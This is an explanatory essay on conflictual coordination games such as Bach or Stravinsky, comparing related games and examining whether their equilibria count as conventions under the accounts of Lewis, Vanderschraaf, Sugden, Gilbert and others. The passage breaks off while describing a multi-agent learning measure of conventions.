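# Conventions in coordination games where the players prefer different outcomes

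## What is a conflictual coordination game?

In a conflictual coordination game, all the players gain by settling on a common way of acting, but they disagree about which way is best. In the standard example, two people want to spend an evening together, and each can go to a Bach concert at one hall or a Stravinsky concert at another. One prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather attend the same concert than go to their favorite alone. They must choose at the same time, without talking.

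The pattern also appears in politics and business. Osborne's textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* mentions two officials of one political party who disagree about the best stand on an issue, but who would both lose if they confused voters by taking different ones. It also mentions two merging firms that need a common computer technology, though each would like to keep its own. CORE Econ's *Coordination games and conflicts of interest*, part of an online economics textbook, describes two programmers on a joint project, one better at Java and the other at C++. In each case both sides want to coordinate, but if they do, at least one of them gets only its second choice.

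### Bach or Stravinsky

A *game*, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's preferences over every combination of actions that might result. *Payoffs* are numbers that stand for those preferences, with a higher number for an outcome the player likes better. Call the concertgoers Beth, who prefers Bach, and Stan, who prefers Stravinsky. The usual payoffs, with Beth's first, are these:

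| | Stan goes to Bach | Stan goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Beth goes to Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Beth goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Many books call this game the Battle of the Sexes. Bach or Stravinsky is the same game with the same initials.

Play can settle only at a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing their own action while the others keep theirs. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium because switching alone would cut Beth's payoff from 2 to 0, or Stan's from 1 to 0. By the same reasoning, both going to Stravinsky is also an equilibrium. The mismatches are not equilibria. If each is alone at their own favourite, either could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by joining the other, and if each is at the other's favourite, either could raise it from 0 to 2 by switching.

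Both equilibria are *strict*, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. Both are also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. The players therefore can't use mutual benefit to choose between them. For example, moving from Bach to Stravinsky lowers Beth's payoff and raises Stan's.

In *Nash Equilibrium*, Osborne interprets an equilibrium as a steady state among experienced players. Suppose many Beths and many Stans meet at random every evening and learn what the other kind usually does. If everybody goes to Bach, nobody has a reason to stop, and the same holds for Stravinsky. Either could be the stable norm, and the theory doesn't predict which.

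The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If Stan goes to Bach with probability *q*, Beth expects 2*q* from Bach and 1 − *q* from Stravinsky. These are equal when *q* = 1/3, so only then is she willing to randomise. She strictly prefers Bach if *q* is higher and Stravinsky if it is lower. By the same argument, Stan is willing to randomise only if Beth goes to Stravinsky with probability 1/3. In this equilibrium, each player therefore picks their own favourite with probability 2/3, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a *mixed-strategy* equilibrium, and the two without randomising *pure*.

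The mixed equilibrium, in which each player goes to their own favourite concert with probability 2/3, is a poor outcome for both. They miss each other with probability 5/9, either because each goes to their own favourite (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9) or because each goes to the other's (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). They meet at Bach with probability 2/9 and at Stravinsky with probability 2/9, so each has an expected payoff of 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3. Both players get the same payoff, but each would get more, a payoff of 1, if they always met at the other's favourite concert.

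Oddly, each player's behaviour in the mixed equilibrium depends on the other's payoffs and not on their own. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) uses a more general form of the game, in which each player gets 0 for missing the other, 1 for meeting at one of the two outcomes, and a positive number *u* for meeting at the other one. If that other outcome is Bach, Beth's *u* is 2 and Stan's is 1/2. In the mixed equilibrium, Beth goes to Bach with probability 1/(1 + Stan's *u*), which is 2/3, and Stan with probability 1/(1 + Beth's *u*), which is 1/3. If Beth's taste for Bach grows until her *u* is 5, she goes there as often as before, but Stan's probability drops from 1/3 to 1/6, because he has to randomise in a way that keeps her indifferent between her two options.

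It is hard to believe that people reason like this, and Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, concedes that the notion lacks robustness because an indifferent player has no reason to randomise in the required proportions. One of two ways to defend it is to read the probabilities as shares of a population, so that two thirds of the Beths always insist on Bach and one third always give in. The other comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1973 that if each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, in ways only that player knows, then each player typically has a single best action every time, but the choices look random to an outsider, in about the required proportions.

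### When company stops mattering enough

Giving every mismatch a zero implicitly assumes that Beth, when alone, enjoys Bach no more than Stravinsky. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025) point out in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the "Battle of the Sexes" game* that this assumption doesn't fit the original story well. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who introduced the game in 1957, described a man who much prefers a prize fight and a woman who much prefers the ballet, but gave each of them −1 whenever they went to different events, even if each went to their favourite.

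Luzzati and colleagues build each payoff from two parts instead, one for being together and one for being at one's favourite event. Let company be worth 5 and the favourite 4. In the concert version, meeting at Bach then gives Beth 9 and Stan 5, going separately to their favourites gives each of them 4, and a swap gives them nothing. The two pure equilibria survive, because 5 beats 4. (The mixed one gets worse. Each player now insists on their favourite nine times in ten, and they miss each other 82 times in 100.)

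If the value of company falls to 3, giving way brings 3 and holding out alone brings 4, so both players go to their own favourite whatever the other does. The coordination problem is gone, and they spend the evening apart. If company is still worth 3 but the favourite is worth 4 to Beth and only 2 to Stan, the only equilibrium is for both to go to Bach. The game is therefore a conflictual coordination game only as long as *both* players value company more than their favourite. Whether they do is an empirical question about the people concerned, and anyone who starts from the payoff table has already assumed an answer.

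One player can also have more at stake than the other without changing the game's structure. In CORE Econ's example, the programmer who prefers Java gets 4 and the other gets 3 if both write in Java. If both write in C++, they get 3 and 6, and if each uses the language they prefer, they get 2 each. Both writing in Java is an equilibrium, and so is both writing in C++. But C++ produces 9 in total and Java only 7, so if the two can share the pay, the C++ programmer can compensate the other and leave both better off than under Java. If they can't, the Java programmer has good reason to hold out for Java.

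### A shared coin toss

Beth and Stan can do better than the mixed equilibrium if they both see the same coin toss and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They then never miss each other, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5, more than twice the 2/3 they get from randomising separately.

Nobody has to enforce this arrangement. After heads, Stan expects to find Beth at Bach, so going to Stravinsky would bring him 0 instead of 1. Still, the arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because players who randomise in a Nash equilibrium do so independently. Robert Aumann, who formalised the idea in 1974, called it a *correlated equilibrium*. Each player acts on a signal, the players' signals may be related, and no player, given the signal they observed, expects to gain by acting differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*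 (2007) gives the everyday example of drivers at a crossing, who match their actions to a traffic light they can all see.

The coin need not be fair. If it lands heads with probability *p*, Beth's expected payoff is 1 + *p* and Stan's is 2 − *p*, so a suitable coin can produce any division between the two pure equilibria. Luzzati and colleagues also report a method without a coin, which Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suggested in 1996. Both players simultaneously say "odd" or "even", and they go to one concert if the words match and the other if they differ. If either player picks a word at random, the other cannot change the odds. Luzzati and colleagues doubt that real couples would do this, and think each partner would very likely argue for their own favourite.

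A signal also leaves the old equilibria in place, because the coin coordinates the players only if they expect each other to follow it. If Beth is sure that Stan will go to Stravinsky whatever the coin shows, she should go there too.

### The neighbouring games

Several well-known games resemble this one, and the table shows how they differ. The row player's payoff comes first, and bold type marks the pure equilibria. The Hawk-Dove payoffs come from a game in Osborne's survey, and the others come from *Nash Equilibrium*.

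| Game (first action, second action) | Both take the first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky (Bach, Stravinsky) | **2, 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1, 2** |
| Pure coordination (Bach, Stravinsky) | **2, 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | **2, 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Hawk-Dove (dove, hawk) | 6, 6 | **2, 7** | **7, 2** | 0, 0 |
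| Prisoner's dilemma (stay quiet, inform) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **1, 1** |

In a pure coordination game, the players rank the outcomes the same way. Here both prefer Bach, and their only difficulty is guessing what the other will do. Both choosing Stravinsky is also an equilibrium, and people can get stuck in it. Osborne mentions the view that users settled on VHS in this way even though Betamax was the better video format.

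In the stag hunt, a game based on a story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep at it, while anyone can catch a hare alone. They agree that sharing a stag is best, but doubt about each other holds them back, because a hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing if someone else chases a hare. Beth and Stan, by contrast, disagree about which concert is better, and neither concert is the riskier choice for both of them.

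The prisoner's dilemma is even less like a conflictual coordination game. It has only one equilibrium, so the players have no choice between equilibria to disagree about. Each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both inform. Both would prefer that both stayed quiet, but neither can bring that about alone.

Hawk-Dove is the closest relative of a conflictual coordination game and the easiest to mistake for one. Two animals contest some prey, and each can be aggressive (hawk) or passive (dove). Each does best by being aggressive if the other is passive, and passive if the other is aggressive. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in each of which one animal claims the prey and the other yields. As in the concert example, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, since each animal prefers the one in which it claims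 the prey. The animals must do *different* things, but this does not set Hawk-Dove apart. When a telephone call drops, one person should ring back and the other should wait, and each would rather wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats this as a coordination problem, though an "impure" one.

Best replies do not distinguish the two games either. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* uses a payoff form that covers every two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, including Hawk-Dove. In that form, the Hawk-Dove payoffs in the table reduce to the same pair as the concert payoffs, 2 and 1/2, and give the same mixing probabilities. But the reduction subtracts the part of each payoff that a player's own action cannot affect, and the two games differ in that part. In Hawk-Dove, the animal that yields gets 2 and would get 6 if its opponent turned passive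 too, so it would like the opponent to deviate. Stan, sitting through Bach, does not want Beth to leave, because he would drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is a *coordination equilibrium* if each player also wants the others to conform, given that nearly everyone does. Both pure equilibria of Bach or Stravinsky are coordination equilibria, but neither pure equilibrium of Hawk-Dove is.

Hawk-Dove also differs from Bach or Stravinsky in that private signals can raise the players' average payoff above what a public coin toss between the pure equilibria gives. Suppose a referee picks one of three plans with equal probability (both passive, only the row player aggressive, only the column player aggressive) and tells each player only their own part. A player told to be passive knows that the opponent is equally likely to be passive or aggressive, and so expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7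 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from disobeying. A player told to be aggressive knows that the other is passive, and gets 7 from obeying instead of 6. Each player gets 5 on average, as Osborne calculates, which is more than the 14/3 from the mixed equilibrium or the 4.5 from the coin toss. In Bach or Stravinsky, no such scheme can improve on the coin toss, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 3.

### Where the name comes from

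Luce and Raiffa published the game in *Games and Decisions*, mainly to show how much more complicated games become when one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. They already suggested the coin toss as a remedy for a couple who can talk beforehand. Aumann later used Beth and Stan's payoffs to explain correlated equilibrium, with the choices labelled top, bottom, left and right. Luzzati and colleagues note that he didn't mention Luce and Raiffa.

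The economist Thomas Schelling first became entranced by game theory through reading the book, according to Zeckhauser's *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality*. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling complains that the theory had taken pure conflict as its model and had little to offer where conflict and mutual dependence mix. He illustrates the possibilities with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching him, their interests are completely opposed. If both win by getting off at the same station, no matter which, their interests coincide. If both win by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, they are playing Bach or Stravinsky.

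Schelling found no good English word for the relation between two such players, who are neither partners nor opponents, and settled on "mixed-motive game". He reserved "coordination game" for games in which the players' interests coincide perfectly, so "conflictual coordination game" would be close to a contradiction in his usage. But "mixed-motive game" is a very broad term. It covers any game in which the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways, including the prisoner's dilemma, Hawk-Dove and even the stag hunt.

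The narrower name comes from Vanderschraaf and Richards's *Joint beliefs in conflictual coordination games* (1997), which applied it to bargaining in crises and to the provision of public goods. They studied games with more than two players. Nash equilibrium tacitly assumes that players treat the others' choices as independent, but someone facing two opponents might well think that both will stand firm or both will give way. Vanderschraaf and Richards allowed for such joint beliefs and let players revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The beliefs converged to equilibria in which the others' choices were no longer independent, but this made coordination less likely than independent beliefs did. Correlation evidently doesn't help when it exists only in what players believe about each other, whereas Beth and Stan benefit because they both see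 the coin and act on it.

### A definition for groups

Most conventions involve many people, who fall into groups with different tastes. Köster, McKee and colleagues adopted the name "conflictual coordination game" for this case in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). They also gave it a formal condition, which they needed for simulated agents that prefer different colours of berry.

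An agent's *taste* is its own ranking of the outcomes, apart from what others do. Let U_g(E) be the payoff that agents with taste *g* can expect when everyone plays their part in equilibrium *E*. The *group objective* G_g is the set of equilibria, among those under consideration, at which this payoff is highest. The game is conflictual when no equilibrium belongs to every group's objective (⋂ G_g = ∅).

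The condition classifies most of the games above sensibly. Beth's objective contains only Bach and Stan's contains only Stravinsky, so the sets don't overlap and the game is conflictual. If both prefer Bach, the sets coincide and the game is not conflictual. The stag hunt is not conflictual because everyone's objective is the stag, and neither is the prisoner's dilemma, because its only equilibrium is trivially the best equilibrium for every player.

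Köster and colleagues also state the condition in words: individuals who do not share the same reward profile (the rewards that determine an agent's taste) prefer different equilibria. With two groups, this matches the formula, at least when each group has a single favourite. With three, it is stricter than the formula. Suppose two groups like red berries best but differ about second place, while a third group likes blue best. No equilibrium suits all three, so the formula counts the game as conflictual, even though two groups with different tastes have the same favourite. Ties allow another case. If one group is equally happy with red and blue, another with blue and green, and a third with green and red, then any two groups could settle on a colour that both like best, but all three together could not. The formula seems the better guide here, because three groups can still be in conflict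 when two of them agree.

In another respect the formula is too broad, because Hawk-Dove satisfies it. Each animal prefers a different equilibrium, the one in which it claims the prey. But Hawk-Dove fails a premise that Köster and colleagues state separately, that everyone is better off with any convention than with none. The animal that yields gets 2, but it would get 6 if both were passive and can expect 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium, so it is better off without a convention. Stan, by contrast, gets 1 from a convention of going to Bach, which is more than the 2/3 he can expect at the mixed equilibrium or the 0 he gets on any evening when the two miss each other.

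For the premise to hold even in Bach or Stravinsky, mixed equilibria must count as failures to coordinate, although they are Nash equilibria too. As Köster and colleagues phrase it, the premise also requires that even the person who likes a convention least values it more than anyone values having none. Taken literally, this compares one person's payoff with another's, which we cannot do if payoffs represent only each player's own preferences. It is enough that each player does better under any of the candidate conventions than they would without one.

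## When does an equilibrium count as a convention?

People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and they could have settled on something else. Driving on the right is the usual example. Some equilibria don't meet both conditions, including one in the prisoner's dilemma and one in Bach or Stravinsky.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by informing whatever the other does, so neither needs any expectation about the other. There is also no other equilibrium they could have reached.

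The mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky fails for a different reason. It leaves each player indifferent between the two concerts, so expecting Stan to play his part gives Beth no reason to play hers. The equilibrium is not strict, and Skyrms (2023) points out in *Quasi-Conventions* that no equilibrium in which players randomise independently can be strict. Stan would even like Beth to deviate, because if she always went to Stravinsky, his expected payoff would double to 4/3 and hers would stay the same.

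According to Skyrms, the game theorist Ken Binmore drops the requirement of strictness so that mixed equilibria can be conventions too. A population in which two thirds of the Beths always insist on Bach would then have a convention, but an odd one, because no individual Beth would have any reason to keep to her part.

### Lewis's definition

In *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis (1969) wanted to explain how language could be conventional even though nobody ever agreed on it. The first such agreement would already have required a language. He argued that a convention needs no agreement. People hit on a solution to a recurring coordination problem, perhaps by luck, and the precedent leads them to expect the same solution next time.

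The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting definition. A regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention if, whenever its members face a certain recurring situation:

- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that nobody deviate, provided that at least all but one conform;
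- there is another regularity, incompatible with this one, about which everyone would have the same conditional preference.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Suppose that many Beths and Stans meet in pairs every evening and all go to Bach. After enough evenings, they expect each other to go there. Lewis observes that how firm this expectation must be depends on the payoffs. The person who likes the convention less needs more confidence that the other will conform. Beth does better at Bach if she thinks the chance of finding Stan there is above 1/3, but Stan does better there only if he thinks the chance of finding Beth there is above 2/3.

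The preference for general conformity holds too, because going to Bach is a coordination equilibrium. Going to Stravinsky is also one, so the required alternative exists. The preferences that a convention requires are conditional on what nearly everyone already does, so it doesn't matter here if Stan wishes the whole population went to Stravinsky.

### How similar must the preferences be?

The requirement of roughly similar preferences is harder to satisfy. Beth and Stan agree that failing to meet is the worst outcome, but they disagree about which of the two meetings is better.

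Lewis gives no cut-off. He comes closest to a test earlier in the book, where he limits himself to situations in which "coincidence of interest predominates". He means that the differences between the players' payoffs within any one outcome are small compared with some of the differences between outcomes.

One of Lewis's own examples is a conflictual coordination game. Two people can meet at any of three places, and each gets 1 for meeting plus a bonus for the place. One person's bonuses are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so their payoffs from meeting are 1.5 and 1, 1.2 and 1.2, or 1 and 1.5. Their payoffs differ by at most 0.5 within any one outcome, while the largest difference between outcomes is 1.5. Lewis accepts this as a coordination problem, so he didn't intend to rule out every conflict over which equilibrium is best.

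In Bach or Stravinsky with the usual payoffs, the corresponding figures are 1 and 2, which fit less well. If the payoff for meeting at one's own favourite rises from 2 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the figures become 9 and 10, and it would be a stretch to say that Beth and Stan have approximately the same preferences. (Lewis allows the payoffs to be rescaled before the comparison, which lowers the figures, but the gap between the players' payoffs still grows.) Stan still gets 1 by joining Beth at Bach and 0 by staying away, and Beth still wants him there. Meeting at either concert remains a strict coordination equilibrium however large the gap becomes.

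This result depends on treating every failure to meet as equally bad. In Luzzati and colleagues' version, company and the favourite event have separate values. The gap between the players' payoffs within an outcome is the value of the favourite, and the largest difference between outcomes is the sum of the two values. The game is a coordination problem only if company is worth more than the favourite, so the gap is always less than half the difference. Lewis's restriction is therefore fairly natural where people can enjoy their favourite alone, but much less so where a failure to coordinate is bad for everyone, as with the party officials who disagree about the best stand.

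Lewis could drop the requirement and still exclude games of pure conflict. He notes that even these games can have coordination equilibria, but they have them only when some payoffs are tied. Because one player's loss is always another's gain, a lone deviation can't hurt everybody, so the players can't all strictly prefer conformity. The preference for general conformity is therefore enough to exclude such games. Lewis would have to give up the idea that it hardly matters to anyone which convention prevails, but his definition would then cover conventions with clear winners and losers. I see nothing in the rest of the definition that would exclude them.

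### Conventions that some players want others to break

Peter Vanderschraaf proposed a wider definition in two papers, from 1995 and 1998, and later built a theory of justice on it. In the 1998 version, a convention is a strict correlated equilibrium, which means that players may act on signals, such as a shared coin toss, and anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off. Lewis's definition is more demanding, as Skyrms explains, because it requires that a lone deviation make everybody worse off. Vanderschraaf's definition does not require the players to have similar preferences.

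Vanderschraaf describes such an arrangement as conditionally self-enforcing, which involves three conditions:

- each player has a decisive reason to follow the arrangement, if they expect everyone else to;
- with different expectations, at least one player would have had a decisive reason to deviate;
- both of these facts are common knowledge.

Informing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not count as a convention, because no change in expectations would give a suspect reason to stay quiet. The mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky does not count either, because nobody has a decisive reason to follow it. Both players going to Bach counts, as does both going to Stravinsky. Following a coin toss also counts, since each player has a decisive reason to follow the coin only if they expect the other to.

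Stan still wants to comply *after* he has lost the toss, so he and Beth don't need to commit themselves beforehand. Skyrms describes a case where commitment is needed. Two people, Xena and Yvette, can each contribute to a public good. If Xena contributes *x* and Yvette contributes *y*, Xena gets *x* + 4*y* − (*x* + *y*)², and Yvette's payoff mirrors hers. They agree to toss a coin to decide which of them contributes 1 while the other contributes nothing. The contributor gets 0 and the other gets 3, so each expects 1.5 beforehand, and neither could do better by refusing to take part. But the loser of the toss would rather contribute only 0.5 and get 0.25. Skyrms calls this a quasi-convention, because it holds only if people can commit themselves before they know the result.

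Hawk-Dove shows what Vanderschraaf's definition lets in. Robert Sugden, an economist, considers the rule that whoever already possesses the disputed item is aggressive and the other person yields. The rule always leads to one of the game's two strict equilibria, so anyone who breaks it alone loses by it. With different expectations they would act differently, since someone who expected the possessor to back down would do better to be aggressive. The rule is therefore a convention for Vanderschraaf. It isn't one for Lewis, because the person who yields would like the possessor to break it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with payoffs that don't quite work. They give each of two fighters 1/2 and someone who yields to a fighter 0, so yielding is never the best reply.)

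Vanderschraaf's 1995 definition was closer to Lewis's. It required that all players want their intended actions to be common knowledge. If Stan is going to the Bach concert, he is happy for Beth to know. A player about to yield in Hawk-Dove has less reason to reveal it, since an opponent who is unsure might back down.

Sugden's own account defines a convention by its stability rather than by reasons. A convention is a system of evolutionarily stable strategies, which means that once people have established it, a small number of deviants cannot displace it. Suppose everyone goes to Bach and a few Stans start going to Stravinsky. They get nothing, because no Beths are there. Even if some Beths join them, the Stans who stay at Bach do better as long as fewer than a third of the Beths have moved. The mixed equilibrium is not stable in this way. If slightly more than two thirds of the Beths insist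 on Bach, the Stans do better by giving way than by holding out. As more Stans give way, insisting becomes more rewarding for the Beths, and the population moves further from the mixed equilibrium.

Sugden also finds conventions in the prisoner's dilemma, provided the players meet repeatedly. Two academics who exchange houses every summer might each look after the other's house as long as the other does the same, and retaliate for a set number of summers after a lapse. This equilibrium rests on expectations, unlike mutual defection in a single round. Lewis's definition excludes it, because someone who has lapsed would prefer that the other person not retaliate.

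In a conflictual coordination game, these disagreements make little difference to whether the pure equilibria count as conventions. Meeting at either concert is a convention for Vanderschraaf and Sugden, and for Lewis too if he relaxes the requirement of similar preferences. The wider definitions matter mostly for similar games in which one player would welcome a breach by the other.

### In what sense is a convention arbitrary?

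In his foreword to Lewis's book, the philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that the keynote of conventionality is "a certain indifference". The word "big" could have meant "small" for all we care. Lewis's examples encourage this reading. In *Social Convention Revisited* (2008), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert counts eleven sample coordination problems and finds that Lewis says of eight that it "matters little" to people which solution they reach.

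Bach or Stravinsky shows why indifference is the wrong test for a convention. Stan cares a good deal which concert the population attends. Going to Bach is arbitrary only in the sense that going to Stravinsky would have been equally self-sustaining. Lewis's technical definition requires only this kind of arbitrariness, and Gilbert notes the tension between that definition and the language of indifference.

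The philosopher Seumas Miller objects even to the requirement of an alternative. He thinks hunting stag could obviously be a convention, but the requirement rules it out. A hare hunter gets the same whatever the others do, and so has no preference that they hunt hares too. Hunting hares is therefore not a possible convention in Lewis's sense, which leaves stag hunting without an alternative. The objection doesn't affect Bach or Stravinsky, where people at either concert want company.

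Tyler Burge accepts that a convention must have an alternative but denies that the participants must know of one. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is surely still conventional. For Burge, it is arbitrary because it arose by historical accident and because its speakers could have learned a different language with about the same effort and used it for much the same purposes.

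This seems right, and it counts against Vanderschraaf as well as Lewis, since both require common knowledge that an alternative exists. A simple repair is to require that an alternative exist, whether or not anyone is aware of it. In a conflictual game, the repaired definition also covers people who have lost out without knowing it. If the Stans had grown up with Bach and never heard of Stravinsky, going to Bach would still be a convention, and still the one that suits them less.

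The alternative must be a real possibility for the agents concerned, though. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, discuss honeybees, which signal the direction and distance of nectar by a waggle dance. A different dance could have served as well, and different species seem to use different ones. But if a bee's dance is hardwired, the bee could not have conformed to another, so the dance is not a convention in Lewis's sense. It would fail Burge's test too, because a bee can't learn a different dance with comparable effort. (Some philosophers avoid drawing a sharp line by treating arbitrariness as a matter of degree.)

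### Does a convention have to be common knowledge?

Binmore (2008) argues in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* that the common-knowledge condition in Lewis's definition would exclude almost every convention on which real societies depend. In the standard formal theory, a fact can become common knowledge only through a public event, one that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has. Two people making eye contact is such an event, but the millions of people who drive on the right have never all watched each other learn to do so. Richard Moore has also argued against the condition.

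Binmore also denies that coordination needs common knowledge. If Alice texts Bob a proposal to meet for coffee and Bob replies "OK", they will probably meet. Their plan isn't common knowledge, because Bob doesn't know whether his reply arrived.

A well-known model by Ariel Rubinstein seems to show that this should worry them, but Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that its result depends on automatic replies. In the model, only Bob knows when a joint opportunity has arisen, and each message may get lost. The players' computers automatically confirm every message, including confirmations, until one goes missing. If Bob sticks to the safe default when there is no opportunity, then in equilibrium both players always stick to it, however many confirmations they receive. If the players can instead choose whether to confirm, there are many equilibria in which they seize the opportunity, including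 one in which a proposal and a single "OK" are enough.

Binmore also cites an experiment that he and colleagues ran at the University of Michigan. Two players each demanded a sum of money and received it only if their demands were compatible. Binmore treats this game as a more elaborate Bach or Stravinsky, because many different divisions are equilibria and the players disagree about which is best. The subjects first played ten rounds against robots that steered each group towards one of four divisions, then thirty rounds against random members of their own group. Every group ended at an exact equilibrium, but different groups ended at different ones, and afterwards the subjects tended to call their own group's outcome the fair one. According to Binmore, they had no opportunity to make anything common knowledge. The experiment shows that a group can settle on a convention without any public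 announcement, but it is weaker evidence about what the subjects silently took for granted about each other.

Lewis's defenders can reply that he meant something less demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains that his account concerns what people have *reason to believe*, not what they know or actually believe. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because something can be common knowledge in this sense and still be false.

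Lewis's account starts from some state of affairs, such as a long record of people driving on the right. Everyone has reason to believe that the record exists. The record also gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it exists, and that people will keep driving on the right. If people also have reason to think that they share standards of reasoning and background information, an endless chain of reasons follows. I have reason to expect you to keep right, reason to think that you have reason to expect the same of me, and so on. Nobody has to think through all the steps, and Lewis doubted that people often form expectations beyond about the fourth level.

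People also don't need to have witnessed the same events. Lewis points out that someone who has driven all over the United States can infer that an oncoming driver has had much the same experience, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. The economists Cubitt and Sugden (2003) argue in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* that later game theorists overlooked this part of the theory, which rests on an analysis of how individuals reason.

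Binmore's theorem is about knowledge in a strict formal sense, so it doesn't refute an account based on reasons to believe. But his more basic point still holds, because Stan only has to be more than two-thirds confident that Beth will be at Bach to keep going there, and he can gain that confidence from experience. His beliefs about what she expects him to do may strengthen his confidence, but the convention can last without them. Shared reasons to believe seem more useful for explaining how people extend a convention to strangers or new situations than for deciding whether they have one.

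### Is it wrong to break a convention?

Gilbert objects that Lewis's definition contains no "ought", which she considers essential to a convention. In her example, a social circle has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few people still send them. The convention survives as a standard that people fail to meet, whereas Lewis would have to say that it no longer exists.

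Lewis anticipated part of this complaint. He argued that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against their own and everyone else's preferences, and other people will reproach or distrust them for it. The argument applies even to the losers in a conflictual coordination game. If Stan fails to turn up at Bach, he lets Beth down and spoils his own evening. It applies less well to Hawk-Dove, where a possessor who backs down acts against their own interest but the other player has no reason to object.

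Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, because a group of rational people could satisfy Lewis's whole definition without ever thinking that anyone ought to conform. On her account, a convention is a principle of action that the members of a group jointly accept, and by accepting it they become jointly committed to it. Each member then owes the others conformity, though not necessarily as a moral obligation, and the others have the standing to rebuke anyone who fails to conform.

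The two accounts therefore describe Stan's absence differently. For Lewis, Stan has made a mistake or misjudged what Beth would do. For Gilbert, if he and Beth had jointly accepted going to Bach, Stan has also failed to give her something he owed her. This obligation could be a heavier burden for players who owe conformity to an arrangement they would not have picked. But it is doubtful that every convention involves a joint commitment, since strangers who keep right on the road may only want to avoid a crash.

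Gilbert has since become more conciliatory. In her 2008 article, she describes the two accounts as "not incompatible" and recommends that anyone trying to understand social order use both. For games defined by payoffs alone, Lewis's kind of account is easier to apply, because payoffs don't specify what people think they owe each other.

### Wanting to conform without liking the convention

Lewis describes people who follow a convention as having a *conditional preference* for conformity, meaning that each wants to conform if the others do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made this idea central to her theory of social norms, especially in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She contrasts it with an unconditional preference, which does not depend on what other people do. People put up umbrellas in the rain to stay dry and would do so even if nobody else did, so this common behaviour is not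 a convention. Informing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not a convention either, since each suspect prefers to inform whatever the other does.

Bicchieri also distinguishes two kinds of expectation on which a preference can depend, *empirical* expectations about what others will do and *normative* expectations about what others think one ought to do. Empirical expectations are enough to sustain a convention that solves a coordination problem. A social norm in her sense needs both kinds, because following it may go against a person's immediate interest. This distinction accounts for Gilbert's example of thank-you notes without making every convention normative. Sending the notes can remain a recognised norm even when few people do it, while a convention of going to Bach requires only that each player expects the other to go.

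In Bach or Stravinsky, each player has an unconditional taste for one composer but chooses a concert based on where they expect the other to go. Beth likes Bach better whatever Stan does, yet she would follow him to Stravinsky if she expected him there. When the convention is Bach, her taste and her conditional preference both favor Bach. Stan's taste is for Stravinsky, and he goes to Bach only because he expects Beth to be there. He conforms as willingly as she does, in the sense that neither would gain by switching alone. But he would switch as soon as he thought that more than a third of the Beths had gone over to Stravinsky, while Beth would stay at Bach until she thought that more than two thirds of the Stans had left.

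## Can a convention be detected from behaviour alone?

If most of a town attends a Bach concert, an observer can't tell from that alone whether the town has a convention. People may go because they expect company there, or because they like Bach. Researchers who simulate the emergence of norms often rely on such counts. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes a strand of work in which a norm has emerged once a sufficient fraction of agents follow it. But if 22 of 24 people like Bach best and none of the 24 cares about company, 92 per cent will go to the Bach concert without any convention. Taste can also produce a steady split, with the Bach lovers always in one hall and the Stravinsky lovers in the other.

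The observer therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what people would do if every group simply followed its taste.

### Distance from taste

Köster and colleagues propose such a baseline for their simulation, in which agents eat berries and can replant them in any of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, so everyone gains from agreeing on one.

The measure starts from a *signature*, a rule that turns any state of the world into a set of shares, one for each possible outcome, that add up to 1. Here it is the share of berries in each colour. Köster and colleagues set three conditions for a valid signature:

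- It must lie causally downstream of what the agents do.
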